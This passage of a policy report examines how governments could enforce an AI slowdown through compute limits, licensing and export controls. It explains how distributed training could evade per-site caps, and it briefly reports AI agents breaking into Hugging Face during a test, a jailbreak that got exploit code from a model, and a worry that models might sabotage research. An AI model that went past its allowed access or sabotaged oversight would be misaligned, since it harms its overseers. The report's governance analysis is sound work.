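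Nuclear inspectors also have advantages that AI inspectors would lack. Enrichment leaves tiny particles of uranium on walls and equipment, and in 2003 the IAEA found such traces at a workshop in Tehran even though Iran had renovated it. Chips leave no similar trace in a room after they are removed. An undeclared enrichment plant is suspicious in itself, whereas the world has thousands of legitimate data centers. A government that handed over its secret chips could also keep a copy of the model it had trained on them.

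A cluster of 10,000 H100s uses far more electricity than a few thousand centrifuges enriching uranium, so a large hidden data center gives off much more heat than Fordow did, which helps inspectors. This advantage disappears for small sites. The nuclear record may also make detection look easier than it is, because it includes only the plants that somebody eventually found.

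## What happens when training needs fewer chips, or chips in many places?

A small hidden data center is hard to find, but it poses little danger as long as training a dangerous model takes tens of thousands of chips in one building. That protection is weakening because developers are learning to train one model across many sites, and better methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given capability.

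### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Chips in an ordinary training run exchange updates about once a second. In the simplest arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the data and averages its weight changes with those of the other groups. The copies have to stay identical, so a group that finishes early waits for the slowest one.

The links inside a data center carry hundreds of gigabits per second, while a typical home connection uploads at about 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that, at home upload speeds, each update to a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, would take about eight days to exchange. The run needs about 235,000 updates, so training would last about 5,000 years.

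### Exchanging updates less often

The best-known solution is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. Every site starts with the same weights and trains its own copy alone for many steps. Each one then sends only the difference between its starting and finishing weights, and the sites combine these:

average change = (change at site 1 + ... + change at site M) ÷ M

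All the sites update their weights using this average and begin the next round. If they train alone for 100 steps in each round, they exchange data a hundredth as often. According to Epoch AI, the original experiments went up to 500 steps per round with only a small loss in performance.

Later versions also shrink each message by sending only the largest changes, rounded to a few bits. Each site saves what it left out and adds it to the next round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined 30 training steps between exchanges with messages compressed more than 146-fold, cutting traffic to about 1/4,400 of the ordinary amount.

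The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, and the average of two good models can be worse than either. The loss of efficiency grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI reports that going from one site to eight was like cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, and extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single data center. The loss seems to be smaller for larger models. The review *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites experiments in which DiLoCo improved with model size and in some settings beat ordinary training.

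In the newest version, sites no longer wait for one another. A coordinating program merges changes from whichever sites are ready, and a site that has failed catches up later. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) matched ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion weights in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, using eight groups of chips and about a hundredth of the bandwidth. They were mainly trying to make large runs more reliable. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, their method kept 88 percent of the computing useful, compared with 58 percent for ordinary training. AI companies therefore have a good commercial reason to keep improving methods that also weaken limits on cluster size.

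### How far the largest runs lag the frontier

The table compares Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, with three models trained over the internet. The compute figure for Pluralis-8B is an estimate based on a standard rule of thumb, six operations per weight for each token of training text.

| Model | Who took part | Weights | Training compute | Fraction of Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
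| INTELLECT-1 | Up to 14 approved sites | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 1/8,000 |
| Covenant-72B | Anyone with at least eight B200s | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 1/1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 330 contributors, mostly with consumer GPUs | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | 1/19,000 |

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest collaborative run of its kind. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023, but did worse on several tests of common sense. The comparison is rough because Llama 2 learned from almost twice as much text and the training data differed. Still, it suggests that in 2026 an open group working over the internet could approximately match a good model from 2023.

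Pluralis-8B is smaller but was trained on much more modest equipment. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (*Agora*, 2026) trained it over 40 days while contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run got 63 percent as much training out of its computing power as a cluster of H100s would have. Each contributor's machine held only one slice of the model, so nobody outside the organizing company could have taken the whole model.

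Authorities would then have to decide whom to order to stop. Seizing one contributor's computer would barely affect the run. The company behind Pluralis-8B operated the service that admitted new machines, so a government could have acted against the company. However, the code is public, and another organizer could start a run in a less cooperative country.

Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest internet runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because volunteers would have to gather an enormous number of chips. The largest volunteer computing project so far, Folding@home, peaked at a speed that would produce about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly what GPT-4 took. That total is far below the frontier but above two of the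 proposed ceilings. Covenant-72B already used half as much compute as the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, and one more year of 20-fold growth would take internet runs to about 10²⁵.

Large companies can also link their own data centers, using dedicated cables instead of the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a training run across 23 American sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of optical fiber. The sites would draw 10 gigawatts in total and could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, a hundred times Grok 4's training compute. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Google has already split training for Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings.

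Nobody could hide such a project, since each site would need at least 300 megawatts. It would still get around a rule that capped each data center separately. Regulators can prevent this by counting linked sites as one, as BIS does in its rule on chip rentals.

### What this does to limits on each site

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman (2026) estimated what a well-funded developer could train using only sites too small to be monitored. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, tested MIRI's draft treaty, which exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s. He assumed home-quality internet connections and a training run of up to two years.

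The second column of the table gives the cost of the hardware, and the third gives the amount of computing that would produce an equally good model in one data center. The two diverge because small sites have too little memory for a large model, and training a small model for much longer than usual brings diminishing returns.

| Training compute reached | Hardware cost | Equivalent in a single data center |
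|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

A startup could afford to exceed the lowest compute limit by spreading training across many sites. Going from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations this way costs more than a hundred times as much, but improves the model only about as much as tripling the compute normally would, because training across thousands of sites is so inefficient. With today's methods, hiding a frontier training run this way would be very poor value.

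The estimates for the largest runs are uncertain. Rahman based his main efficiency figures on experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated up to 300-fold in model size and 250-fold in the number of copies. He usually assumed that performance would get worse beyond the tested range, and Covenant-72B did better than his early settings predicted. But he also assumed the developer had all the text it needed, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run needs more unique text than anyone has yet assembled from the open web. The conclusion about 10²⁴ FLOP is much better supported, since Covenant-72B came within a factor of two of that amount in public.

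Larger unmonitored sites would make distributed training easier. If governments exempted or missed sites of 1,000 H100s, a ninety-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 370 such sites, even if slow links caused no loss. If distribution tripled the hardware needed, as Rahman estimates for a smaller run over home-quality connections, the developer would need 1.1 million H100s, about as many chips as Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for worldwide. Spreading that run over two years would cut the number to about 140,000, roughly a fifth of the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers took to China through 2025. A limit on the size of each site therefore needs to be backed by a good count of all chips.

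### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress weakens limits even if nobody trains across several sites. The estimates Barnett cites range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers measure different things. The 3-fold estimate covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, but not gains from later stages such as reinforcement learning.

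A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ once methods have become 100 times as efficient. The time this takes is:

years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly improvement)

| Yearly cut in compute needed | From 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ FLOP | From 10²⁶ to 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 11 years | 23 years |
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 60-fold | 13 months | 2.2 years |

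At the 6-fold rate, about five years from now a single server could produce a capability that today takes about 37,000 H100s running for ninety days.

The slowest rate in the table is Rahman's assumption, made after corresponding with Scher and colleagues, that their treaty would slow progress in methods to 50 percent a year. That assumption may be optimistic, but past rates are also poor guides to a slowdown because researchers achieved them while the supply of chips was growing quickly.

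By Rahman's figures, the hardware for a hidden training run costs $3.8 billion at 10²⁶ FLOP and $1.6 million at 10²⁴ FLOP. If training became a hundred times more efficient, a small startup could therefore afford to secretly develop a capability that would otherwise take the budget of a government or a giant company. Better methods of distributed training would lower the cost further.

### Capability without a large training run

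A developer who starts from published weights can skip most of the work of training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is the largest open model by training compute in Rahman's data, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Rahman estimates that matching that total on small hidden sites would take about $441 million of hardware, but anyone can download the finished model. A secret run is therefore worthwhile only for someone who wants a model better than the best open one, or different from it. A new ceiling would not remove models already in circulation, and Barnett rates the release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

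An open model is also a starting point for further training, so the MIRI draft separately bans fine-tuning above 10²³ FLOP. Many useful changes take far less compute. Lidin and colleagues turned Covenant-72B into a chatbot by training it on another 14.8 billion tokens, which took about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP by the six-operations rule. This was about a 75th of the compute used in the original run and below the level at which the draft would require approval.

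Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one, so the new model's developer benefits from the computing that went into the stronger model without repeating it. If Lidin and colleagues had used a stronger model's answers as their 14.8 billion tokens, their training would have taken the same amount of computing, and generating the answers would have taken more. A company that sells access to a closed model can look for customers who collect answers in bulk and cut them off, but nobody can cut off users of an open model. Distillation mainly helps followers catch up, though, so a ceiling that holds back the leading developers also limits what others can copy from them.

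Inference scaling, which gives a finished model more computing for each answer, can partly replace a larger training run. The developer pays for the extra computing with every answer, so the method suits a few valuable problems better than a service for millions of people. Unfortunately, those problems might include weapons design and AI research.

Developers have already spread reinforcement learning over many sites. Epoch AI describes INTELLECT-2, a run that improved an existing model with 32 billion weights by collecting attempts at tasks from more than 800 machines. Those machines used four times as much compute as the ones adjusting the weights. A developer who started from an open model could likewise skip pretraining, the hardest part of training to distribute.

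### Lower limits, memory limits and network monitoring

Governments could respond to better training methods by lowering the thresholds every year. If methods improve 3-fold a year, a ceiling that began at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 10²² after about four years to keep restricting the same capability. Four H100s can perform that much in ninety days, and research workstations commonly have four to eight GPUs, so inspectors would then be checking universities and small businesses. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs from their analysis, but contributors trained Pluralis-8B mostly on them. Barnett thinks limits on computing would probably become unworkable if a single consumer GPU could train a dangerous model.

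Rahman proposes also requiring owners to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The MIRI draft measures a cluster only by its speed, but memory determines how large a model a site can hold, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. By his estimate, the limit would cut the largest model an unregistered site could hold from 240 billion weights to about 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites to train a model of equal quality, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about 50 percent more. A workstation or a single eight-chip server would stay below the limit, so the rule would affect few ordinary owners.

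Network monitoring is much less promising. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data, but admits that a competent adversary might evade detection. Rahman rates this approach as very ineffective, because most traffic is encrypted and the amounts involved are small by household standards. A cap on everyone's internet speed would do more, but no government is likely to accept the drawbacks. Monitoring would work better against companies that link their largest sites, since each connection in Epoch AI's 23-site example would carry 30 times as much data as a big transatlantic cable.

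Rahman also rated the main countermeasures by how well they would work against private groups and states, and by the burden on everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
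| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgments, but they are well reasoned. Running hundreds of small sites takes more chips, money and staff than running a large one, so there are more purchases to trace and more people who might talk. That offsets some of the advantage of using sites too small to detect. A state can hide its purchases and imprison whistleblowers, and Rahman rates no measure above medium against states. Location checks also depend on hardware that most existing chips lack.

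### Restricting research

The other way to keep a threshold useful is to slow the research that weakens it. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary for a slowdown lasting more than a few months. The MIRI draft would ban work that makes AI generally more capable, and some research on distributed training could fall under a ban too. Restricting distributed training research would be awkward to enforce, because the same methods help an ordinary data center run better, as Google's work on reliability shows. A ban also couldn't withdraw what researchers have already published, including DiLoCo and the code for Pluralis-8B.

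Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could check that others are obeying such restrictions. Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that developers came up with about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or about 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s can do that much computing in about four days, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

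Enforcement is easier because researchers usually need bigger, more visible clusters to find out which ideas are worth using. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Inspectors could also interview the people able to advance the frontier, since there are perhaps only tens of thousands of them. But researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate.

Scher lists 28 possible measures. Those against secret projects include rewards for whistleblowers, search warrants and sting operations. Known AI companies could have resident auditors, as American nuclear power plants have had since 1978, and software that checks their code for forbidden research without showing the code to inspectors. Scher acknowledges that some measures aren't ready and others may prove undesirable. He includes polygraphs, although scientists have not established that they are reliable for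 screening. Five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, would encourage compliance without verifying it.

A ban could work without perfect detection, because most companies and investors avoid obvious crimes. Scher guesses that a ban would cut frontier research effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. Nobody knows how much progress the remaining researchers could make. How much the ban would hinder legitimate science would depend on what governments prohibited, which Scher leaves open. Much of the research that makes a chatbot cheaper to run could also make a dangerous model cheaper to train.

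Automated AI research would change what inspectors have to look for. Software that does research is easy to copy and much harder to find than a person, especially if it runs on consumer hardware. Inspectors would then learn little from interviewing researchers or watching their careers. But at declared data centers, they could review everything an AI system does, which raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. They could also restrict the chips to approved models. Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of the research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect.

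How quickly those systems could improve methods depends on how much they need large experiments, and Scher notes that nobody has established this publicly. Limits on big clusters would hold automated researchers back too if large experiments are essential, but would barely slow them if small ones are enough.

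## Can governments enforce a slowdown by licensing developers?

Limits on chips don't control what a company does with the chips it lawfully owns, and automated AI research may need only a fraction of those. A government can reach that research by regulating the company. Few companies can train frontier models, and their executives, bank accounts and customers are subject to court orders. But regulating these companies doesn't stop a project the authorities don't know about.

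### How a license would work

A company would apply for a license before any training run above a set amount of compute, such as the 10²⁵ FLOP in *A Narrow Path*. The application would state the planned compute, the data center, how the weights would be protected, and which test results would make the company stop. The regulator could refuse the license or attach conditions, such as a halt for testing partway through the run. Data centers and cloud providers could then turn away any large run without a license, and would not have to judge whether it was safe.

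The closest American proposal is the National AI Charter Act, a framework that Representative Pramila Jayapal released in October 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), Congress would have to authorize any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, while a new federal authority would charter smaller ones. Charters would need approval every ten years, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Because the framework licenses companies rather than training runs, it would slow development only if the authority wrote limits into the charters. It also doesn't define "AI company," and Jayapal has not introduced it as a bill.

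Under the same framework, executives would certify their company's safety and compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorized systems or disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Personal liability matters because shareholders pay a company's fines, whereas each of the many engineers needed for a secret training run would risk prison. But engineers who fear prosecution may also hide honest mistakes, so a regulator would need to protect people who report accidents promptly.

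### What chip controls miss

In July 2026, AI agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test that used an unreleased OpenAI model. Counting chips would not have exposed the problem, because the company was entitled to run them. An auditor inside the company could have seen which model was running, what it had access to and how closely staff were watching it.

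An auditor could also see how a company divides its compute. Inspectors at a data center have to infer from power readings whether a chip is training a model, whereas the company's scheduling records list the team and project that used each chip. The auditor could learn from these records how much compute goes to AI systems doing AI research, which the proposed ceilings on single training runs would not limit.

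Some bills would also fail to cover internal use. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. The bill therefore might not have applied to the breach that prompted it.

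The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the activity posed an "imminent catastrophic risk." Developers would also send Commerce confidential assessments of the risks from internal use and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, as Fist and colleagues describe. Among the main bills, the power to suspend development comes closest to a way to halt training in an emergency. It would not support a gradual slowdown, because the Secretary would have to find that the risk was imminent and catastrophic.

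### Four ways to pace American companies

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project set out four options for slowing frontier development in the United States alone. They suggest starting with the simplest, a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. The other three would let some development continue.

A compute-share rule would require companies to spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research. Auditors with extensive internal access would check the percentages. Safety research is hard to tell apart from work that makes models more capable, so companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research. A company would then have little reason to hide a valuable new method in that research, because its competitors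 could read it.

That would leave at most 5 percent for everything else, which is still a lot of compute at the largest companies. If the rule counted all of Google's roughly 5 million H100-equivalents, 5 percent would be 250,000, enough for about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days, which is more than Grok 4's training used. The allowance would also grow as the company added chips. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure capabilities directly and adjust the shares if progress is too fast, so the rule depends heavily on those measurements.

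As an alternative to compute shares, companies could use only older models to automate AI research, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. One reader of the AI Futures Project's post objected that it is hard to say when training ends. Developers keep adjusting models after release, and a regulator would have to decide whether each update restarted the nine months.

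The most ambitious option is a ceiling on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government might require, for instance, an existential risk of less than 1 percent per month. Companies could then choose the cheapest way to stay under the ceiling, such as using less efficient but safer methods. Lifland and colleagues consider this the ideal system, but say it needs more preparation and leaves more room for government incompetence or malice. Their example limit would still allow a risk of about 11 percent over a year and 70 percent over ten years. Nobody can measure such a risk to within a percentage point, so companies and regulators would argue over the assessors' judgment.

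### Giving evaluators a right to stay

All but the simplest of these options require outsiders to have access inside the company. Amodei promised in September 2026 to admit independent evaluators to Anthropic, and according to an opinion piece in Observer, they examined its latest model before release. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, has also worked inside Anthropic.

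The evaluators' access is voluntary. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out that a company can cooperate while the findings have little effect on it, then narrow that access once an audit threatens to limit its training. Bank examiners have a legal right to enter banks. To enforce a slowdown, evaluators would need the same right at AI companies, along with pay that doesn't depend on the company they examine.

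Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already require pacing, but no American statute mentions compute shares or caps on training. A detailed estimate in the same discussion was that a new law and its implementing rules would take four to six years. A critic replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after September 11. Either timeline is possible, but Congress would act that quickly only after a shock, and a law written in days would probably resemble the crude pause more than the risk ceiling.

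A voluntary route might be faster. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi quotes the policy analyst Samuel Hammond, who suggests an industry agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. That section protects companies from antitrust law when they cooperate on a plan the government has approved. The companies could fund a body to monitor them and enforce coordinated delays. Such an agreement could bind the companies that joined, but it would do little to restrain one that refused.

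### What existing law can do

The European Union currently has the strongest powers over developers. Its AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and requires the developer to test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the EU market. These powers apply to models that companies supply in the EU, so they would do little about a model that a company trained in Texas and used only for its own research.

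American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report regularly on catastrophic risks from internal use. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, about 1 percent of the estimated cost of renting the chips for GPT-4's training run. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315. Regulators could learn from state-mandated disclosures that a company was moving too fast, but fines of this size would not stop it.

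| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Strongest sanction | Reach over training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; withdrawal from the EU market | Little, unless the model reaches the EU market |
| California SB 53 | In force | $1 million per violation | Risk reports only |
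| New York RAISE Act | Starts January 1, 2027 | $3 million for a repeat violation | Safety plans and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Emergency order to suspend a model | Both |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Shutdown order; $20 million a day for defying it | Only systems offered to others |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | None | Promises only |

The Kill Switch Act's fines would hit smaller companies much harder than larger ones. At $20 million a day, the fines would equal a year's revenue in 25 days for a company earning $500 million a year, the smallest the bill covers, and in almost seven years for one earning $50 billion. For the largest developers, the shutdown order therefore matters more than the fine.

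The White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump has no penalties. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The accord commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Earlier promises give little reason to rely on it. In an August letter, which Zvi reproduces, Senator Sanders quoted pledges by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to stop development under certain conditions. He argued that AI had met those conditions and that the companies were still racing ahead.

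By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared House committees but none had reached a floor vote (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues 2026) describes a reworked FRONTIER Act that would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. The bill's Republican co-author has not accepted the changes, and a Republican president could veto the result.

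### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

The US government has already used export controls to force a developer to withdraw a frontier model. The order was about cybersecurity, not slowing AI, but it is the best evidence so far of how quickly the government can act against a developer.

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary system for developers to show the government new models up to 30 days before release. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one.

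On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison's log (2026) shows that his access to Fable ended at 9:59 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

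On June 26 Commerce let certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day, after nineteen days offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. The company also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the controls, DW reported.

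No court had to approve the order, and Anthropic complied the same evening. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't easily defy the government that controls its exports. But the letter restricted who could use the models and did not forbid Anthropic from training new ones. American employees could have kept using the models for research. An export rule can slow a developer by shutting out its foreign staff, but limiting training would require a different law.

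The legal basis was weak. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The second rule names particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to all foreigners. Commerce had also never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had advised for years that using software remotely was not an export, and BIS now faces the same difficulty with chip rentals. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but Anthropic got its models back sooner by negotiating.

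The order was also arbitrary in several respects. The government did not publish it, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that it was unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labeled a supply chain risk in February. Anthropic says that in its own testing, several weaker models, including its Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. If that is right, the government withdrew one product for a capability that others shared. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the order locked out Canadians while loopholes let advanced chips go to China.

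BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government based it on its own assessment of the risks, not on a reported phone call from Amazon's chief executive. He also warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if developers ignore the voluntary system. McGuire concluded that the system was effectively mandatory. Companies may obey an unwritten rule out of fear, but they can't plan around it, and a later administration can drop it without explanation.

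### Would developers move abroad?

A company could try to avoid a license by moving its training, its staff or its legal headquarters. Moving only one would accomplish little if the license covered the others. A developer that sent its researchers to London but trained in Texas would still use a data center under American law. One that trained in the Gulf but kept its managers in California would still have people whom American courts could punish. The license would also have to cover foreign subsidiaries, since a company can create one with a few documents. To reduce their taxes, American technology companies moved profits to Irish and Bermudan subsidiaries while most of their engineers stayed in the United States.

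A developer would find it hard to move its whole operation out of the United States. Taking chips out of the country would count as an export, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require a license. The developer could instead rent chips abroad, but BIS could put a condition on new sales, as it did for Chinese customers. A new site with 100,000 H100s would also need more than 125 megawatts of power before cooling. Investors would have to accept the risk of American penalties, and the company would still want American customers.

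Staff are easier to move than data centers, but governments can regulate their own citizens abroad. The US rules of October 2022 restricted Americans from helping certain Chinese chip factories without a license, and some chipmaking companies withdrew American staff within days. A similar rule for AI developers would not stop researchers of other nationalities, many of whom work at the leading AI companies. If a few of them left to start a company abroad, they would still need chips and money, but the American government would have less power over them.

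Other regulated industries suggest that a government's strongest hold on a company is control over access to customers. A drug maker can manufacture in India, but it needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration to sell in the United States, and the agency inspects foreign plants. Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange that for years avoided naming a headquarters, came under American jurisdiction because it kept serving American customers. In 2023 it pleaded guilty to American charges and agreed to pay more than $4 billion.

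A developer that used its model only for its own research would have no customers to lose, but it would still need chips, so enforcing its license would depend on controls over chip sales. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a regime that would deny advanced chips to any country without certified rules for frontier developers. A country that attracted companies by refusing to regulate them would then have few chips to offer. Denying chips would work best against new projects, since a country could keep using the chips it already had.

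No AI rule so far has burdened developers enough to show whether they would leave. Most would probably stay during a slowdown of a year or two, because building elsewhere takes time. A ten-year slowdown would give companies time to move and other governments time to invite them.

### Regulatory capture

The companies with the most to gain or lose from a license are also helping to write the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes an OpenAI plan that would write the California, New York and Illinois measures into federal law and stop states from adding their own. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would also override some state laws. Under that bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it threatened, in the near future, to cause over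 $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

Those conditions would have prevented an order like the one against Fable, which is good protection against arbitrary treatment. They would also rule out a precautionary slowdown, because no one could show that a particular training run was about to kill 50 people. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a stricter Senate draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. That draft would also override state laws.

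Critics of licensing usually worry that it will protect big companies from small ones. Anthropic's framework exempts developers that earn less than $500 million a year from AI and spend less than $1 billion on AI research, so most startups would face no new paperwork. A cap on training could still entrench the leaders, since nobody could overtake them by training a larger model. Fist and colleagues want any intervention to avoid concentrating power in a few companies. Any cap that leaves existing models in use makes that difficult, unless the government also limits what the models' owners may charge or requires them to sell access to competitors.

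Companies can also use enforcement against one another. The report that led to the Fable order came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also develops its own models. There is no public evidence that Amazon acted to hurt a competitor, but under a permanent system, every developer would have a reason to report its rivals' flaws. That could help safety if the regulator tested every model against the same published standard.

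### Would China take the lead?

The most common objection to a purely American license is that Chinese companies would keep going. Lifland and colleagues answer that domestic pacing would slow China as well, because Chinese developers would have less capable American models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. *America First* argues that the need for global coordination depends on China being able to overtake the United States, and questions whether it could, because only the United States can now produce a frontier model. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese strategy of accepting a lag of one or two years while moving faster to put AI into robots, drones and other products.

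These replies support a short slowdown better than a long one. Suppose the United States is one year ahead and a license halves its speed. If China kept its full speed, it would catch up in two years. If weaker American models also cut China's speed by a quarter, catching up would take four years. The lead might shrink faster if Chinese companies got more chips or stole a model, so chip controls and security at American companies would affect how long the slowdown could last.

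China requires security assessments before some AI services can launch, but its controls on developers focus on political content and social stability. Chinese officials suspect that American calls for a slower pace are a coordinated attempt to hold China back, Observer reports, and Amodei's proposals to restrict chip sales to China strengthen that suspicion. Chip controls would make an American slowdown safer to attempt, but they would also make it harder to persuade China to join.

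## Who would enforce a limit between states?

A government can enforce a license by taking a company to court, but nobody can do that to the United States or China. A limit binding both countries would therefore depend on what each can find out about the other and how each would respond to a breach.

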